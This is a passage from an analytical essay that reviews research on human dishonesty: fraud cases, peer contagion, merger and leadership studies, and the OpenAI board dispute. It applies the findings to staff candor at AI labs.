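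Another case, in 2026, concerned a 2002 paper on procrastination that Ariely wrote with Klaus Wertenbroch. Data Colada's *[138] Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026) presented evidence of fraud in one of the paper's experiments. Wertenbroch found the evidence convincing and requested a retraction in July, and *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on September 2. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged serious anomalies but wrote that neither his records nor his memory could answer the questions they raised. He later said in a video, quoted by Retraction Watch, that the data could not be trusted and that he was not sure how this had happened.

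Harvard investigated Gino, concluded that she had committed research misconduct, and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies the misconduct and sued Harvard. On November 2, 2026, a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims. The judge found a substantial basis in evidence for Harvard's sanctions but stressed that he had not decided whether Gino committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*).

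Gino's lawyers had argued that Harvard relied on its own committee's findings instead of proving the accusation, Ethier (2026) explained in *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question*. In late November she asked the judge to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract. According to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, she argues that forensic experts on both sides disagreed with a timeline of computer files that Harvard used against her. Harvard's counterclaim that she submitted a falsified dataset in her defense is still pending, as is its motion for sanctions over evidence she allegedly destroyed.

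We can judge the 2012 paper without deciding whether Ariely or Gino did anything wrong, because fabricated data aren't evidence, whoever fabricated them. But authorship matters when judging the rest of the literature. Ariely co-authored the experiments on contagion, moral reminders and signing first, and Gino co-authored two of the three. A reader who finds all three in a book on workplace ethics may think separate teams confirmed that small cues change honesty, but the teams overlapped. Outsiders found the problem in the insurance figures because the data were public. Nobody can check the data from the contagion experiment, with the actor and the T-shirts, in the same way.

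### Bankers who think about banking

These three papers contain little about employees. An experiment on bankers is closer to the situation in an AI lab, because its participants were employees in an industry with a reputation to defend. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tested whether the culture of banking makes people dishonest. They randomly assigned 208 bank employees to be reminded of either their work or their leisure time. The bankers then tossed coins in private and could earn up to about $200 by lying about the results.

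Dolan (2020) reports the outcome in *Banking culture may not necessarily have a corrosive effect on honesty*. Bankers who thought about leisure reported winning about 50% of tosses, as honest people would. Bankers who thought about work reported winning 58.2%, which means they claimed roughly one losing toss in six as a win. The design rules out one kind of selection as an explanation for the gap. Banking may well attract dishonest people, but both groups consisted of bankers.

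Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment in 2019 with 1,282 participants from five populations on three continents. Thinking about work made no significant difference to the bankers' honesty. FORRT, an organization that promotes reproducible research, lists this as the only replication in its replication atlas entry *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* and records the outcome as "failed".

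That label is fair but leaves out how the team recruited its banks. Rahwan and her colleagues approached 27 institutions, and 2 joined. She told Dolan that she expected only banks confident in their culture to take part, which would make the original effect harder to find even if it was real. The first study had also received wide, unflattering press coverage. About 30% of the largest sample had heard of it, but this did not explain the smaller effect.

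There may also be real differences between countries. People where the original study took place thought doctors were more honest than bankers, but Rahwan's team found no such gap in the Asia-Pacific location of its largest sample. The 2014 result could therefore be accurate for some bankers in one country, or it could be luck, and the 2019 data can't settle which. They are evidence against the general claim that working in finance makes people lie. Even the original study tested only how a brief reminder of work affected how people reported coin tosses, not how years in a bank affect the honesty of a risk report.

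The 2-in-27 problem applies to AI labs too, because anyone who wants to measure candor inside a lab needs its permission, and the labs most likely to agree are probably those that expect a flattering result. A good score from a lab that volunteered would be weak evidence about the labs that refused. Rahwan advised replicating a striking finding before publicizing it, while organizations still have little reason to say no. Researchers who study candor could do this by recruiting several labs at the start and agreeing to publish whatever they find.

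### Results that never reached a journal

Four famous cases can't establish how trustworthy the rest of the field is. Gerlach and colleagues pooled 565 experiments, covering 44,050 choices, and found substantial signs of publication bias. One of their tests compares small experiments with large ones. Small experiments produce noisier results, so publication bias will make published small experiments look more extreme than large ones.

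The team also estimated what the averages would be without publication bias. A method called trim and fill adds hypothetical missing experiments until the results lie symmetrically around the average. Another method gives more weight to the kinds of results that journals tend to reject. The corrections did not all move the averages in the same direction.

| Task | Average dishonesty before correction | Effect of correcting for publication bias |
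|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver game | 51% of messages false | Higher |
| Coin flip | 31% of losing tosses reported as wins | Almost none |
| Die roll | 30% of the largest possible exaggeration | Lower |
| Matrix task | 17% of unsolved grids claimed as solved | Much lower |

Gerlach and colleagues reported bias in almost all their measures of dishonesty, but their separate tests support this less consistently. When they compared small and large experiments, they found a clear link between experiment size and results only for the share of liars in coin-flip tasks, and a borderline one for the amount of lying in matrix tasks. It is safest to treat the averages as uncertain and the matrix figure as probably too high.

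These corrections also concern how much people lie overall, whereas claims about contagion, reminders, signatures and priming concern a difference between two conditions. Experiments usually get published because they find a difference, so the bias in those claims could easily be worse than the table suggests. The fall from 0.48 to −0.04 for moral reminders gives some idea of how large the bias can be, though one example doesn't show the average.

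The meta-analysis's closest measure of such differences is "normative cues", which combines moral reminders with information about how other people behaved. Across all tasks, these cues shifted dishonesty by about 16 percentage points in the expected direction, but most of that came from sender-receiver games. In matrix tasks, which both the 2008 and 2009 experiments used, the estimate was 10 points with a standard error of about 6, too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

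The pooled experiments are also a poor match for a workplace. About 77% of them used student samples. An estimated 49% of participants lied in laboratory experiments, compared with 26% in field experiments, though the gap is partly due to differences in the tasks used. Even in the field experiments, every choice was anonymous, made only once and could not lead to punishment, because the meta-analysis included only experiments that met those conditions.

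## Estimating how far dishonesty spreads between colleagues

The 2009 experiment with the actor and the T-shirts can't show whether dishonesty spreads, but other researchers have since tested this with better designs. Instead of using an actor, most of them let people lie for money, told some participants how much others were lying, and checked whether this led to more lies.

### Learning that other people lie

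Rauhut (2013), in *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, put 240 participants in groups of ten and had them roll dice in private booths. Players earned the number they reported in Swiss francs, except that a six paid nothing, so honest players would average 2.50 francs. Each player rolled 12 times in each of four paid rounds, and the computer picked one report per round for payment. In one condition, players saw after each round how often their group had reported each payoff. Players in two control conditions did not see this information.

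Players lied in every condition, claiming about 3.30 francs on average. Information about the group raised claims by only 0.10 to 0.14 francs, which could easily be chance. Rauhut extended an earlier dice experiment, *Lifting the Veil of Ignorance* (Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut, 2015), in which each participant reported one roll before the information and one after it. Informed players there lied more than the control group, but later researchers described the average effect as weak at most.

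A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021) had 560 participants click on boxes that hid the numbers one to six and report the first number they found. Reporting a higher number earned them more. The computer recorded the true number, so the researchers could identify each lie instead of estimating the total from how far reports exceeded chance. Participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five, and some learned after every round what percentage of the other four had reported correctly. Learning this raised the share of lies by 1 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the stakes. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for participants' backgrounds and attitudes.

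Both teams also asked participants to guess how much others were lying. The average difference was small, but when the teams separated those who had underestimated the lying from those who had overestimated it, they found a large difference in each group.

| Share who lied | Without information | With information |
|---|---|---|
| Dice, guessed too little lying | 12.7% | 25.6% |
| Dice, guessed too much lying | 56.3% | 21.8% |
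| Boxes, guessed too little lying | 13% | 28% |
| Boxes, guessed too much lying | 48% | 40% |

The usual explanation is that people compare themselves with what they think is normal. Someone who believes that one colleague in ten lies may feel foolish for following the rule after learning that three in ten do, while someone who had assumed six in ten learns that the rule has more support than they thought. A group normally contains both kinds of people, so their reactions largely cancel out. The participants in the box experiment were also nearly right on average. Without information, they believed that 68% of others reported honestly, and the true figure was 72%.

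I would not take the table entirely at face value, though, and neither should a lab.

 

The researchers grouped people by their guesses about how many others lied, but the information had already influenced those guesses. The gap in lying between people who guessed too high and people who guessed too low would therefore shrink even if the information changed nobody's behavior. Liars tend to assume that others lie, so without the information, the people who guess too high include many liars. Once everyone has seen the true figures, wrong guesses in either direction are closer to random, so the share of liars in both groups is closer to the average.

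Other results from the box experiment don't have this problem. Over 20 rounds, 45.8% of participants without information never lied, compared with 31% of those who had it. About 10% of each group lied at every opportunity. So the information seems to have led some honest people to lie occasionally, without creating more habitual liars.

### Seeing one randomly chosen peer

*Conforming with Peers in Honesty and Cooperation* (Isler and Gächter, 2021) came closer to isolating the influence of a single colleague. Its 815 online participants played a game in which they thought of a number from 0 to 9, saw a number drawn by computer, and could claim 50 cents if the two matched. Nobody else could know what number they had thought of. An honest player would claim about 4 matches in 40 rounds, but the average participant claimed 10.8.

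After 20 rounds, 329 of the participants guessed how many matches a peer had claimed and then saw the number the peer had actually claimed. The computer had paired them at random, so selection can't explain the later changes in their claims. For every ten additional matches the peer had claimed, participants claimed about one more in their next 20 rounds. Those who saw a peer with above-average claims increased their own by 0.66, compared with 0.13 among people who saw no peer's claims (d = 0.23). Those who saw a peer with below-average claims reduced theirs by 0.28 (d = 0.17). Both effects are small by the usual rule of thumb.

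Expectations mattered here too. Participants whose peer was less honest than they had guessed later lied more than the control group (d = 0.27), and those whose peer was more honest than they had guessed lied less (d = 0.25). Most participants (58.1%) had overestimated how much their peer claimed, so they found the peer more honest than expected, while 32.8% had underestimated it.

Bad examples may influence people more than good ones, but the evidence on honesty is limited. The harmful influence in this experiment was 1.7 times the size of the helpful one, a difference that could be due to chance. Isler and Gächter noted a similar pattern in work by Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022), which found that seeing peers break social norms had stronger effects than seeing peers follow them.

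### Partners who profit from the same lie

In all these experiments, one person's lie earned nothing for anyone else, whereas colleagues often share the proceeds of a lie. In a typical experiment on collaborative dishonesty, two players each roll a die in private and report the result, and both earn money only if their reports match. Honest pairs would match a sixth of the time. If the first player reports a six, the second can secure the payment for both by also reporting a six.

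*Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), a meta-analysis, combined 123 results from 10,923 participants, who made 87,771 decisions in 21 tasks. When partners played repeatedly, people lied more if their partner lied, and lying increased as the task went on. Groups also lied more when the stakes were high and when the lie did not hurt a third party.

This resembles a team whose members all benefit when a model ships on time. But part of the link between partners' lies comes from the rules of the game. A player who needs to match a partner's false six has to lie to get paid, whether or not the partner's example has changed their view of lying. The result is therefore better evidence about how shared rewards affect honesty than about how dishonesty spreads from one person to another.

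Evidence from universities is weaker than it looks. *Academic dishonesty and its relations to peer cheating and culture* (Zhao, Mao and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 results from 24,181 students and found a correlation of 0.37 between students' own cheating and how much they thought their peers cheated. Squared, that correlation means perceptions of peers account for about 14% of the variation in cheating. Causation could also run the other way, since students who cheat have a reason to believe that everyone does it and may choose friends who cheat. Badly supervised exams could also lead both students and their friends to cheat.

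Zhao and colleagues also started with 79 results and removed 36 as outliers. Removing them barely changed the average, which was 0.40 with all 79 included, but it partly explains why the remaining results are similar.

### Mergers that bring in new colleagues

After the brokerage Stratton Oakmont was expelled from the industry for fraud, many of its financial advisers moved to other firms. An early version of *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) reports that their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds. The new hires may have influenced their colleagues, or the firms willing to hire from Stratton Oakmont may already have had advisers who were inclined to cheat.

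Mergers offer a way around this. When two advisory firms merge, they often combine their offices in the same city, giving advisers colleagues they did not choose. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) gives an example. The acquiring firm has branches in Atlanta, Boston and Chicago, and the firm it buys has branches in Atlanta and Boston. Only the purchased Atlanta branch has a history of misconduct. After the merger, the acquirer's Atlanta advisers work with people who have records of misconduct, while its Boston advisers work with new colleagues who have clean records.

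The researchers then tested whether the Atlanta advisers went on to commit more misconduct than the Boston advisers. Both groups came from the same firm, so its pay scheme, compliance department and reasons for merging can't explain a difference between them. The researchers measured the new colleagues' misconduct from before the merger and the advisers' own misconduct from after it, so the advisers could not have influenced the records of people they had yet to meet. The researchers also accounted for each adviser's past record and that of their previous colleagues.

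Dimmock and colleagues found that advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. That is a relative increase, and misconduct was rare. In the 2015 version of the paper, which covered 483 mergers and put the increase at 38%, 1.80% of advisers committed misconduct in the three years after a merger. Raising that rate by 37% gives 2.47%, or about seven more offenders per 1,000 advisers over three years. This estimate is slightly too high, because the 1.80% already includes advisers whose new colleagues had bad records.

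An adviser's own past was a much better predictor of misconduct. Among those who had committed misconduct in the three years before the merger, 15.2% committed it in the three years after, compared with 1.65% of the rest.

The researchers tested several other explanations. They assigned advisers to random branches within their firms 5,000 times, and none of these simulated mergers produced an effect even half as large as the real one. The estimate barely changed when they accounted for supervisors with bad records. The effect was also similar for advisers from both sides of a merger, which makes it unlikely that one firm's lax branch rules explain it. It seemed stronger between colleagues of similar age or the same ethnicity, though this evidence was weaker.

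The data cover customer complaints that were neither withdrawn nor dismissed in arbitration, so they include only misconduct that somebody noticed. If clients or regulators were already watching a troubled branch closely, an adviser who moved there might attract more complaints without behaving any worse. Still, these data are the best evidence in this section that colleagues influence one another at work, because they cover serious misconduct by professionals over several years.

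### From one colleague to a whole team

If one person's misconduct influences a colleague, the colleague may influence others. Suppose that each additional act of misconduct leads colleagues to commit b further acts. Those acts lead to b × b more, and so on. As long as b is between 0 and 1, the total is:

social multiplier = 1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1 / (1 − b)

Each original act leads to 1.11 acts in total, including itself, when b = 0.1, and to two when b = 0.5. A manager who prevents one original act would also prevent the later acts it would have caused, so a large multiplier would make early intervention much more valuable.

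Here b is the number of percentage points by which an adviser's probability of misconduct rises when the colleagues' rate rises by one point. The 37% from the merger study can't be used as b, because it compares advisers who met a high-misconduct group with advisers who did not, without accounting for how far apart the groups' rates were. Using it anyway would give a multiplier of 1.59. If the gap was 3 percentage points, an increase of 0.7 points in an adviser's probability would make b about 0.23 and the multiplier 1.3. With a gap of 6 points, the multiplier would be 1.13. Both gaps are assumptions, chosen to show how much the multiplier depends on them.

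The experiment with randomly matched peers gives a more direct estimate. Each additional claim by a peer led the participant to make about 0.1 more claims, so b is about 0.1. The multiplier is then about 1.11, if the influence stays equally strong as it passes from person to person.

Le Maux and colleagues tested for a multiplier in their box experiment. Their model contains the same formula, with b replaced by the weight that people give to what they have learned about others. It predicts that anything that directly changes lying will have a larger effect when people can see one another's behavior. When participants had no information about others, very high payoffs reduced lying by 12.5 percentage points compared with low payoffs. With information, the reduction was 10.7 points, not larger as the model predicts, and the difference between the two was well within chance. The experiment could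 have missed a small multiplier, but the result does not support the idea that a few liars will corrupt a whole group.

### Firms that improve because people leave

Tookes and Yimfor (2025) found in *Misconduct Synergies* that new disclosures of employee misconduct fell by 17% to 22% after mergers, although misconduct might be expected to rise if mergers expose advisers to bad colleagues. Their sample contained 510 deals from 2011 to 2020, according to the trade article *Employee Misconduct Declines Post-Merger*. A 2021 version of the paper, with 419 deals, put the fall at 25% to 34%, so the direction is more reliable than the exact figure.

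The main reason was that employees with bad records left, particularly those from the purchased firm. In the 2021 version, the researchers also calculated that misconduct would have remained flat or risen if everyone had stayed.

Both merger studies can therefore be right. A hypothetical merged firm has 1,000 advisers, 60 of whom have recent misconduct on their records. At the reoffending rates from the earlier study, those 60 would account for about 9 cases of misconduct over three years, and the other 940 for about 15.5. If 40 of the 60 leave, and the merger exposes 200 clean advisers to bad colleagues, raising their risk by 37%, the departures prevent about 6 cases and contagion adds about 1.2. Misconduct at the firm falls by roughly 20%, even though some advisers have become more likely to commit it.

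A manager who looked only at the total could easily conclude that the merged firm had a healthier culture. The industry gained less, because many of the people who left joined other advisory firms. Tookes and Yimfor note that the earlier study found no sign of good behavior spreading in the same way, which is a reason not to expect a few honest newcomers to reform a bad team.

Studies of police misconduct disagree. *Causal peer effects in police misconduct* (Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart, 2019) examined about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police, using the change in peers when officers switched groups. It estimated that a 10% increase in misconduct among peers raised an officer's own later misconduct by 8%. Used as b, 0.8 would imply a multiplier of five, far above anything in the experiments. But *Is Police Misconduct Contagious?* (Simpson and Kirk, 2022) found no evidence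 of contagion among officers in Dallas. The results from the two forces differ so much that neither is safe to apply to an AI lab.

### What carries over to a lab team

Shared rewards are probably the closest parallel. If a whole team's bonuses or reputation depend on a release, a colleague who describes sabotage as "logging instability" protects everyone's rewards, and correcting the description puts them at risk. The experiments on collaborative dishonesty suggest that this makes joint misreporting more likely. They also suggest that people lie less when it harms outsiders, but the harm from an unreported safety problem is uncertain and may seem remote.

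Labs should also worry about misconduct that colleagues can see and nobody punishes. Dimmock and colleagues suggest that advisers may learn from one another that misconduct benefits them, how to do it and how to avoid detection, or may just pick up the habits of their branch. An engineer who sees a softened incident report go unquestioned could learn the same things. The effect on any one colleague is probably small, but a lab may have only a few people in a position to notice a given problem.

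Mistaken beliefs about how often colleagues stay silent may matter most, because staff know about the problems their colleagues report but rarely about the ones they keep to themselves. Accurate figures could encourage staff to speak up if they think silence is more common than it is, but could discourage them if they think almost everyone reports everything. The sociologist Heinrich Popitz, as Rauhut recounts, used the term "preventive effect of ignorance" for the way that not knowing how often others break a norm can help sustain it. A lab that wants to publish its internal reporting rate should first find out what its staff think the rate is.

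The effect sizes do not carry over to AI labs. None of these studies measured whether withholding information spreads. The players were also mostly anonymous strangers, and influence between people who have worked together for years could be stronger. A lab would also have no equivalent of the advisers' disciplinary records. Customers who lose money can complain, but nobody outside the lab knows about a warning that an employee never wrote down.

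Departures, which improved the advisory firms, would have the opposite effect on a lab if the people leaving were the ones who report problems.

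## Estimating how far leaders influence the honesty of their staff

A leader could plausibly influence honesty more than a colleague does, because the whole team watches the leader, who also gives orders and has a say over pay. In the case of the engineer with three odd transcripts, the research lead might set an example by talking frankly in a team meeting about a failed run of their own. The lead might also instruct the engineer to keep the write-up vague until after the launch, or create an incentive by recommending a promotion for someone whose reports never delay anything. These three kinds of influence call for different remedies. A lab can rewrite a bonus scheme fairly quickly, but setting an example depends on what a manager is willing to do in front of others.

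### Leaders chosen at random

Comparing the teams of honest and dishonest managers won't separate these routes, or even show that managers matter, because companies choose their managers and people choose whom to work for. In *Do Leaders Affect Ethical Conduct?*, d'Adda, Darai, Pavanini and Weber (2017) avoided this problem by setting up small firms in a laboratory and picking the leaders at random. Before anyone led a firm, each participant, working alone, had a chance to lie for money, which gave a rough measure of personal honesty. The firms then competed, and inflated reports raised a firm's own earnings but left participants as a whole worse off, so lying harmed people other than the experimenter.

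The researchers varied which leaders could address a prominent statement to their firm and which could decide how to distribute money among its members. Firms with active leaders lied more than firms without them. Firms also lied more when their leader had probably lied in the opening stage. Statements influenced followers more than financial rewards did, and leaders who were more inclined to lie were also more inclined to use these powers to encourage lying. Leaders had less influence when firms did not compete.

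Researchers can say only that someone who reported a six "probably lied," because some reported sixes are genuine. If they compared everyone who reported a six in the earlier example of 600 dice players with the rest, 30% of their "dishonest" group would be honest people who really rolled a six, and the researchers would measure only about 70% of the true difference. Misclassifying people in this way makes a leader's influence look smaller than it is.

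Pay may matter more at work than it did in the experiment, where participants divided small sums in a single session. A promotion at an AI lab can be worth a great deal, and everyone can see who gets it. The result on leaders' statements is easier to apply. A leader could make a firm less honest without any authority over pay, so a lab that audits only its bonus scheme would miss what managers write to their teams.

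### Choosing a report that nobody can alter

The experiment with competing firms tested the effects of what leaders say and what they pay for. Amore, Garofalo and Guerra (2022), in *How Leaders Influence (un)Ethical Behaviors Within Organizations*, came closer to testing the effect of a leader's example alone. They put 240 students in Valencia into 60 firms, each with a randomly chosen leader and three workers, for ten rounds of die rolls. Before each roll, players picked a reporting method. With automatic reporting, the computer rolled and recorded the number. With self-reporting, the player rolled a real die in private and could enter any number. Higher numbers earned the firm more money, at the expense of only the experimenter.

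Workers saw their leader's reporting method before choosing their own, but leaders could not send messages. In some firms the leader chose freely, while in others the researchers assigned the method and told the workers so. Half the leaders could also decide how to split the workers' share of the earnings. The table compares workers whose leader used automatic reporting with workers whose leader self-reported. The odds ratios are converted from the published coefficients of the regressions without controls for personal characteristics.

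| Leader's position | Odds that a worker chose automatic reporting | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose the method | 2.0 times as high | Yes |
| Free to choose, and sets workers' pay | 2.6 times as high | Yes |
| Free to choose, equal pay for all | 1.7 times as high | No |
| Method assigned by the researchers | 1.0 times as high | No |

Across the whole experiment, workers chose automatic reporting 18% of the time. Doubling the odds from there would raise the rate to about 30%, which is less than double but still a considerable effect for an anonymous leader who said nothing. Workers apparently responded to the leader's decision rather than to the method itself, since an assigned method made no difference to their choice.

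Amore and colleagues concluded that a leader needs both a free choice and power over pay to influence workers. Their evidence about pay is weaker than they suggest, because the estimates with and without that power differ by less than one standard error. There is therefore no good reason from this experiment to think that power over pay changes a leader's influence.

Even the main result rests on few leaders. Leaders who could choose a reporting method picked automatic reporting in only 27 of 200 rounds, and because each leader chose ten times, as few as three people could have made all 27 choices. Leaders also learned after every round which methods their workers had used. A leader who noticed that two workers preferred automatic reporting might have followed their example, and the results would be much the same.

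Most leaders set a bad example, and some also gave less money to workers who didn't follow it. When a leader was self-reporting, workers who chose automatic reporting had about 2.3 times the odds of getting less than an equal share of the workers' money. Leaders who reported automatically did not single out workers who self-reported. The self-reporting leaders may have been punishing lower earnings rather than honesty, since a worker who gives up the chance to inflate a number usually earns less for the firm. Similarly, a manager who has nothing against accuracy could easily punish an engineer whose accurate report delays a launch.

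Workers learned about these deductions only after the experiment, so it can't show how much the deductions would have discouraged them. Their views on what was acceptable did not differ significantly between conditions. If that null result is right, leaders changed workers' behavior without changing their views of what was acceptable, and a new leader could reverse the effect fairly quickly.

When leaders used automatic reporting, their workers also reported fewer sixes. The odds of a reported six were about a quarter lower, enough to reduce a 50% rate to about 43%. Some of that difference may come from workers who switched to automatic reporting themselves, where a six is just luck. But switching is unlikely to explain all of it, because the difference also appeared in firms with an assigned method, where workers had not switched.

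The nearest equivalent in an AI lab would be a research lead who sends raw test logs to a reviewer outside the team instead of their own summary. On this evidence, requiring every lead to send the logs would stop leads from editing them but might not persuade anyone else to follow. A lead who sends them before any rule exists could have more influence. However, 27 choices by students are too little evidence to base major policies on.

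### Who asks to lead

Appointing leaders at random makes these experiments informative, but managers are not chosen that way. Grosch, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Gender differences in dishonesty when leaders make decisions*, compared leaders who could apply for the role with randomly appointed leaders. Participants reported a die roll for their own pay, then one on behalf of themselves and two teammates, while the computer recorded the true numbers.

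Men who lied for themselves were more likely to apply for leadership, and they kept lying once they had it. Women showed no such link. Women lied less than men when only their own pay was at stake, but they lied more as leaders than they had alone, and the gap between the sexes was no longer significant. The increase in women's lying was significant only when people could apply for the role. A follow-up study suggested that women leaders lied more when they expected most of their team to lie too.

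Grosch and colleagues attribute the increase to the combination of applying and deciding for a team. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the result was significant under one procedure and not the other, and the two results may not differ much from each other. The experiment also measured only the leaders' own reports, so it can't be used to estimate their influence on anyone else. It is useful here as a warning that a company's managers could be less honest than the randomly chosen leaders in the other experiments if ambitious liars put themselves forward for promotion. A lab that promotes only volunteers might want to check how accurate their past reports were.

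### What ethical leadership surveys measure

Most research on this subject is correlational rather than experimental. Researchers ask employees to rate their boss and then compare the ratings with how the employees behave, or say they behave. One widely used questionnaire is the ten-item Ethical Leadership Scale (Brown, Treviño and Harrison, 2005), in which staff rate, for example, whether their leader disciplines people who violate ethical standards, makes fair decisions and can be trusted.

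The literature is large, and one meta-analysis alone, Ng and Feldman (2015), pooled 101 samples. Correlations between ethical leadership scores and staff conduct are typically around 0.2 to 0.4 in size, positive for helpful behavior and negative for misconduct. At 0.3, the scores would account for 9% of the variation in conduct. If leadership caused that variation, the effect would be large enough to matter.

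Fischer, Dietz and Antonakis (2024) argue in *A Fatal Flaw* that a correlation between leaders' questionnaire scores and staff honesty can't be read as a measure of the leaders' influence. The questionnaires cover what a leader does, such as disciplining someone, but also whether the leader is fair or trustworthy, which people judge partly by results. Suppose two managers run identical meetings, and one happens to inherit an honest, successful team. That team will probably rate its manager as fairer. The scores would then correlate with honesty even if neither manager had influenced anyone.

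Larger samples and better statistical models don't help with this, because researchers can only assign what a manager does, not the score the manager gets. The difficulty is worse for candor than for most outcomes, since one item on the scale is whether the leader listens to employees. Staff who speak up and get a hearing will naturally agree with that item, so a correlation between their answer and speaking up is close to circular.

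Defenders of the surveys reply that they should measure perceptions. An engineer deciding whether to report a problem acts on whether they trust the manager, and a neutral observer's count of the manager's actions would miss that. Defenders can also point to studies that measure ratings and conduct at different times, or ask different people for each. This is a reasonable defense of using the questionnaire as a warning sign. If a team rates its lead far lower on trust than other teams rate theirs, the lab should find out why. But the lead can't learn from the rating what to do differently, and measuring ratings and conduct at different times doesn't stop earlier results from influencing the ratings.

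Experiments can test particular acts instead, and the results are mixed. In *Do Ethical Leadership, Visibility, External Regulation, and Prosocial Impact Affect Unethical Behavior*, Belle and Cantarelli gave university students ethical messages before two tasks. The messages reduced dishonesty in the task that affected the students' own pay, but not when students reported their performance in an exercise that raised donations. People may find it easier to excuse a lie that helps a good cause. Staff at an AI lab who believe that their company's success makes the world safer could make a similar excuse, though nobody has tested whether they do.

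### Executives who break rules outside work

Company records avoid the questionnaire problem. *Executives' "Off-the-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2015) found that chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit accounting fraud. *Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) used leaked data from a website for extramarital affairs and reported that companies whose chief executive or finance chief used the site were more than twice as likely to engage in misconduct.

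Both results could occur without any influence on staff, because an executive who personally misstates the accounts would produce the same pattern. A finding by Davidson and colleagues comes closer to showing influence. Chief executives with a taste for luxury goods were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but other insiders at their companies were more likely to do so while those executives were in charge.

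Selection remains the obvious problem with the company studies, which can't isolate the cause of the fraud they examine. A board that doesn't look hard at a candidate's past may not look hard at the accounts either, in which case the board's carelessness explains both the hire and the fraud. Davidson and colleagues also found that board monitoring tended to decline under the luxury-loving executives. That decline could be one way a leader changes a company, or it could be the reason the leader got the job. The randomized experiments avoid the selection problem, but they involve students and dice rather than real fraud.

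### Sam Altman and the OpenAI board

The best-documented dispute over a leader's honesty at an AI lab began on November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities. Four days later, the board agreed to rehire him.

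A special committee of the board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm held dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. It found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the decision to remove him did not stem from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but had not conducted a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in him.

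The review's summary confirms that the board's announcement accurately described the board's reasons, but it includes no finding on whether any particular statement of Altman's was true. It therefore doesn't clear him of dishonesty, though people sometimes cite the review as having done so.

In the spring of 2026, witnesses testified under oath about Altman's honesty in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Helen Toner, a member of the board that removed Altman, described a pattern of behavior related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", Newsday reported. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying". He has also said he regretted his part in the removal.

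Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her and others. She had nevertheless wanted him to stay as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also testified that Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had excused a new model from review by the company's deployment safety board, according to TechYes (2026). She described her criticism as entirely about management.

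Altman denied the central charge, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and blamed part of the dispute on misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The Daily Journal reported that he also doubted candor was the board's full reason for firing him, noting that the board had asked him to come back the next morning.

All this testimony came out in a lawsuit, where Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk owns a competing AI company, and Murati has also founded an AI company. But Sutskever's memo predates the lawsuit, and Murati's support for keeping Altman makes simple hostility a less convincing explanation. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict doesn't settle whether Altman was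 candid with his board in 2023, because the lawsuit was about OpenAI's mission and structure.

Even if the harshest testimony is entirely accurate, it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's staff became less candid, because nobody has published a measure of their reporting before and after the events. The company also changed in other ways at the same time. Murati testified that it had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and it soon had new directors and governance rules. Any of these changes could have affected reporting.

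The known reactions don't show influence in a consistent direction. Sutskever escalated what he saw as lying by writing to the board. Employees who kept quiet would have left no memo for a court to read. Staff could have concluded from Altman's return either that complaints about a leader achieve nothing or that the company would at least investigate them.

### Leaders who voiced risk in public

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi pointed out that the statement asked for the option to slow down later and did not call for a change of pace now. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives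 had signed, and Willison (2026) gave a later count of 1,324 signatures.

*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), contains a copy of the list from the first day, when it had 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533 and OpenAI for 330. Near the top were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and head of safety, Saachi Jain. Some staff left blunt comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the pace of AI puts pressure on labs "to cut corners on safety", and Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a dangerous race.

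Leaders may have made it safer for staff to sign the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so an OpenAI employee who signed was not defying the company. But 267 of the first 1,134 signers (24%) withheld their names, perhaps because they feared for their careers or just wanted to avoid attention from journalists and strangers.

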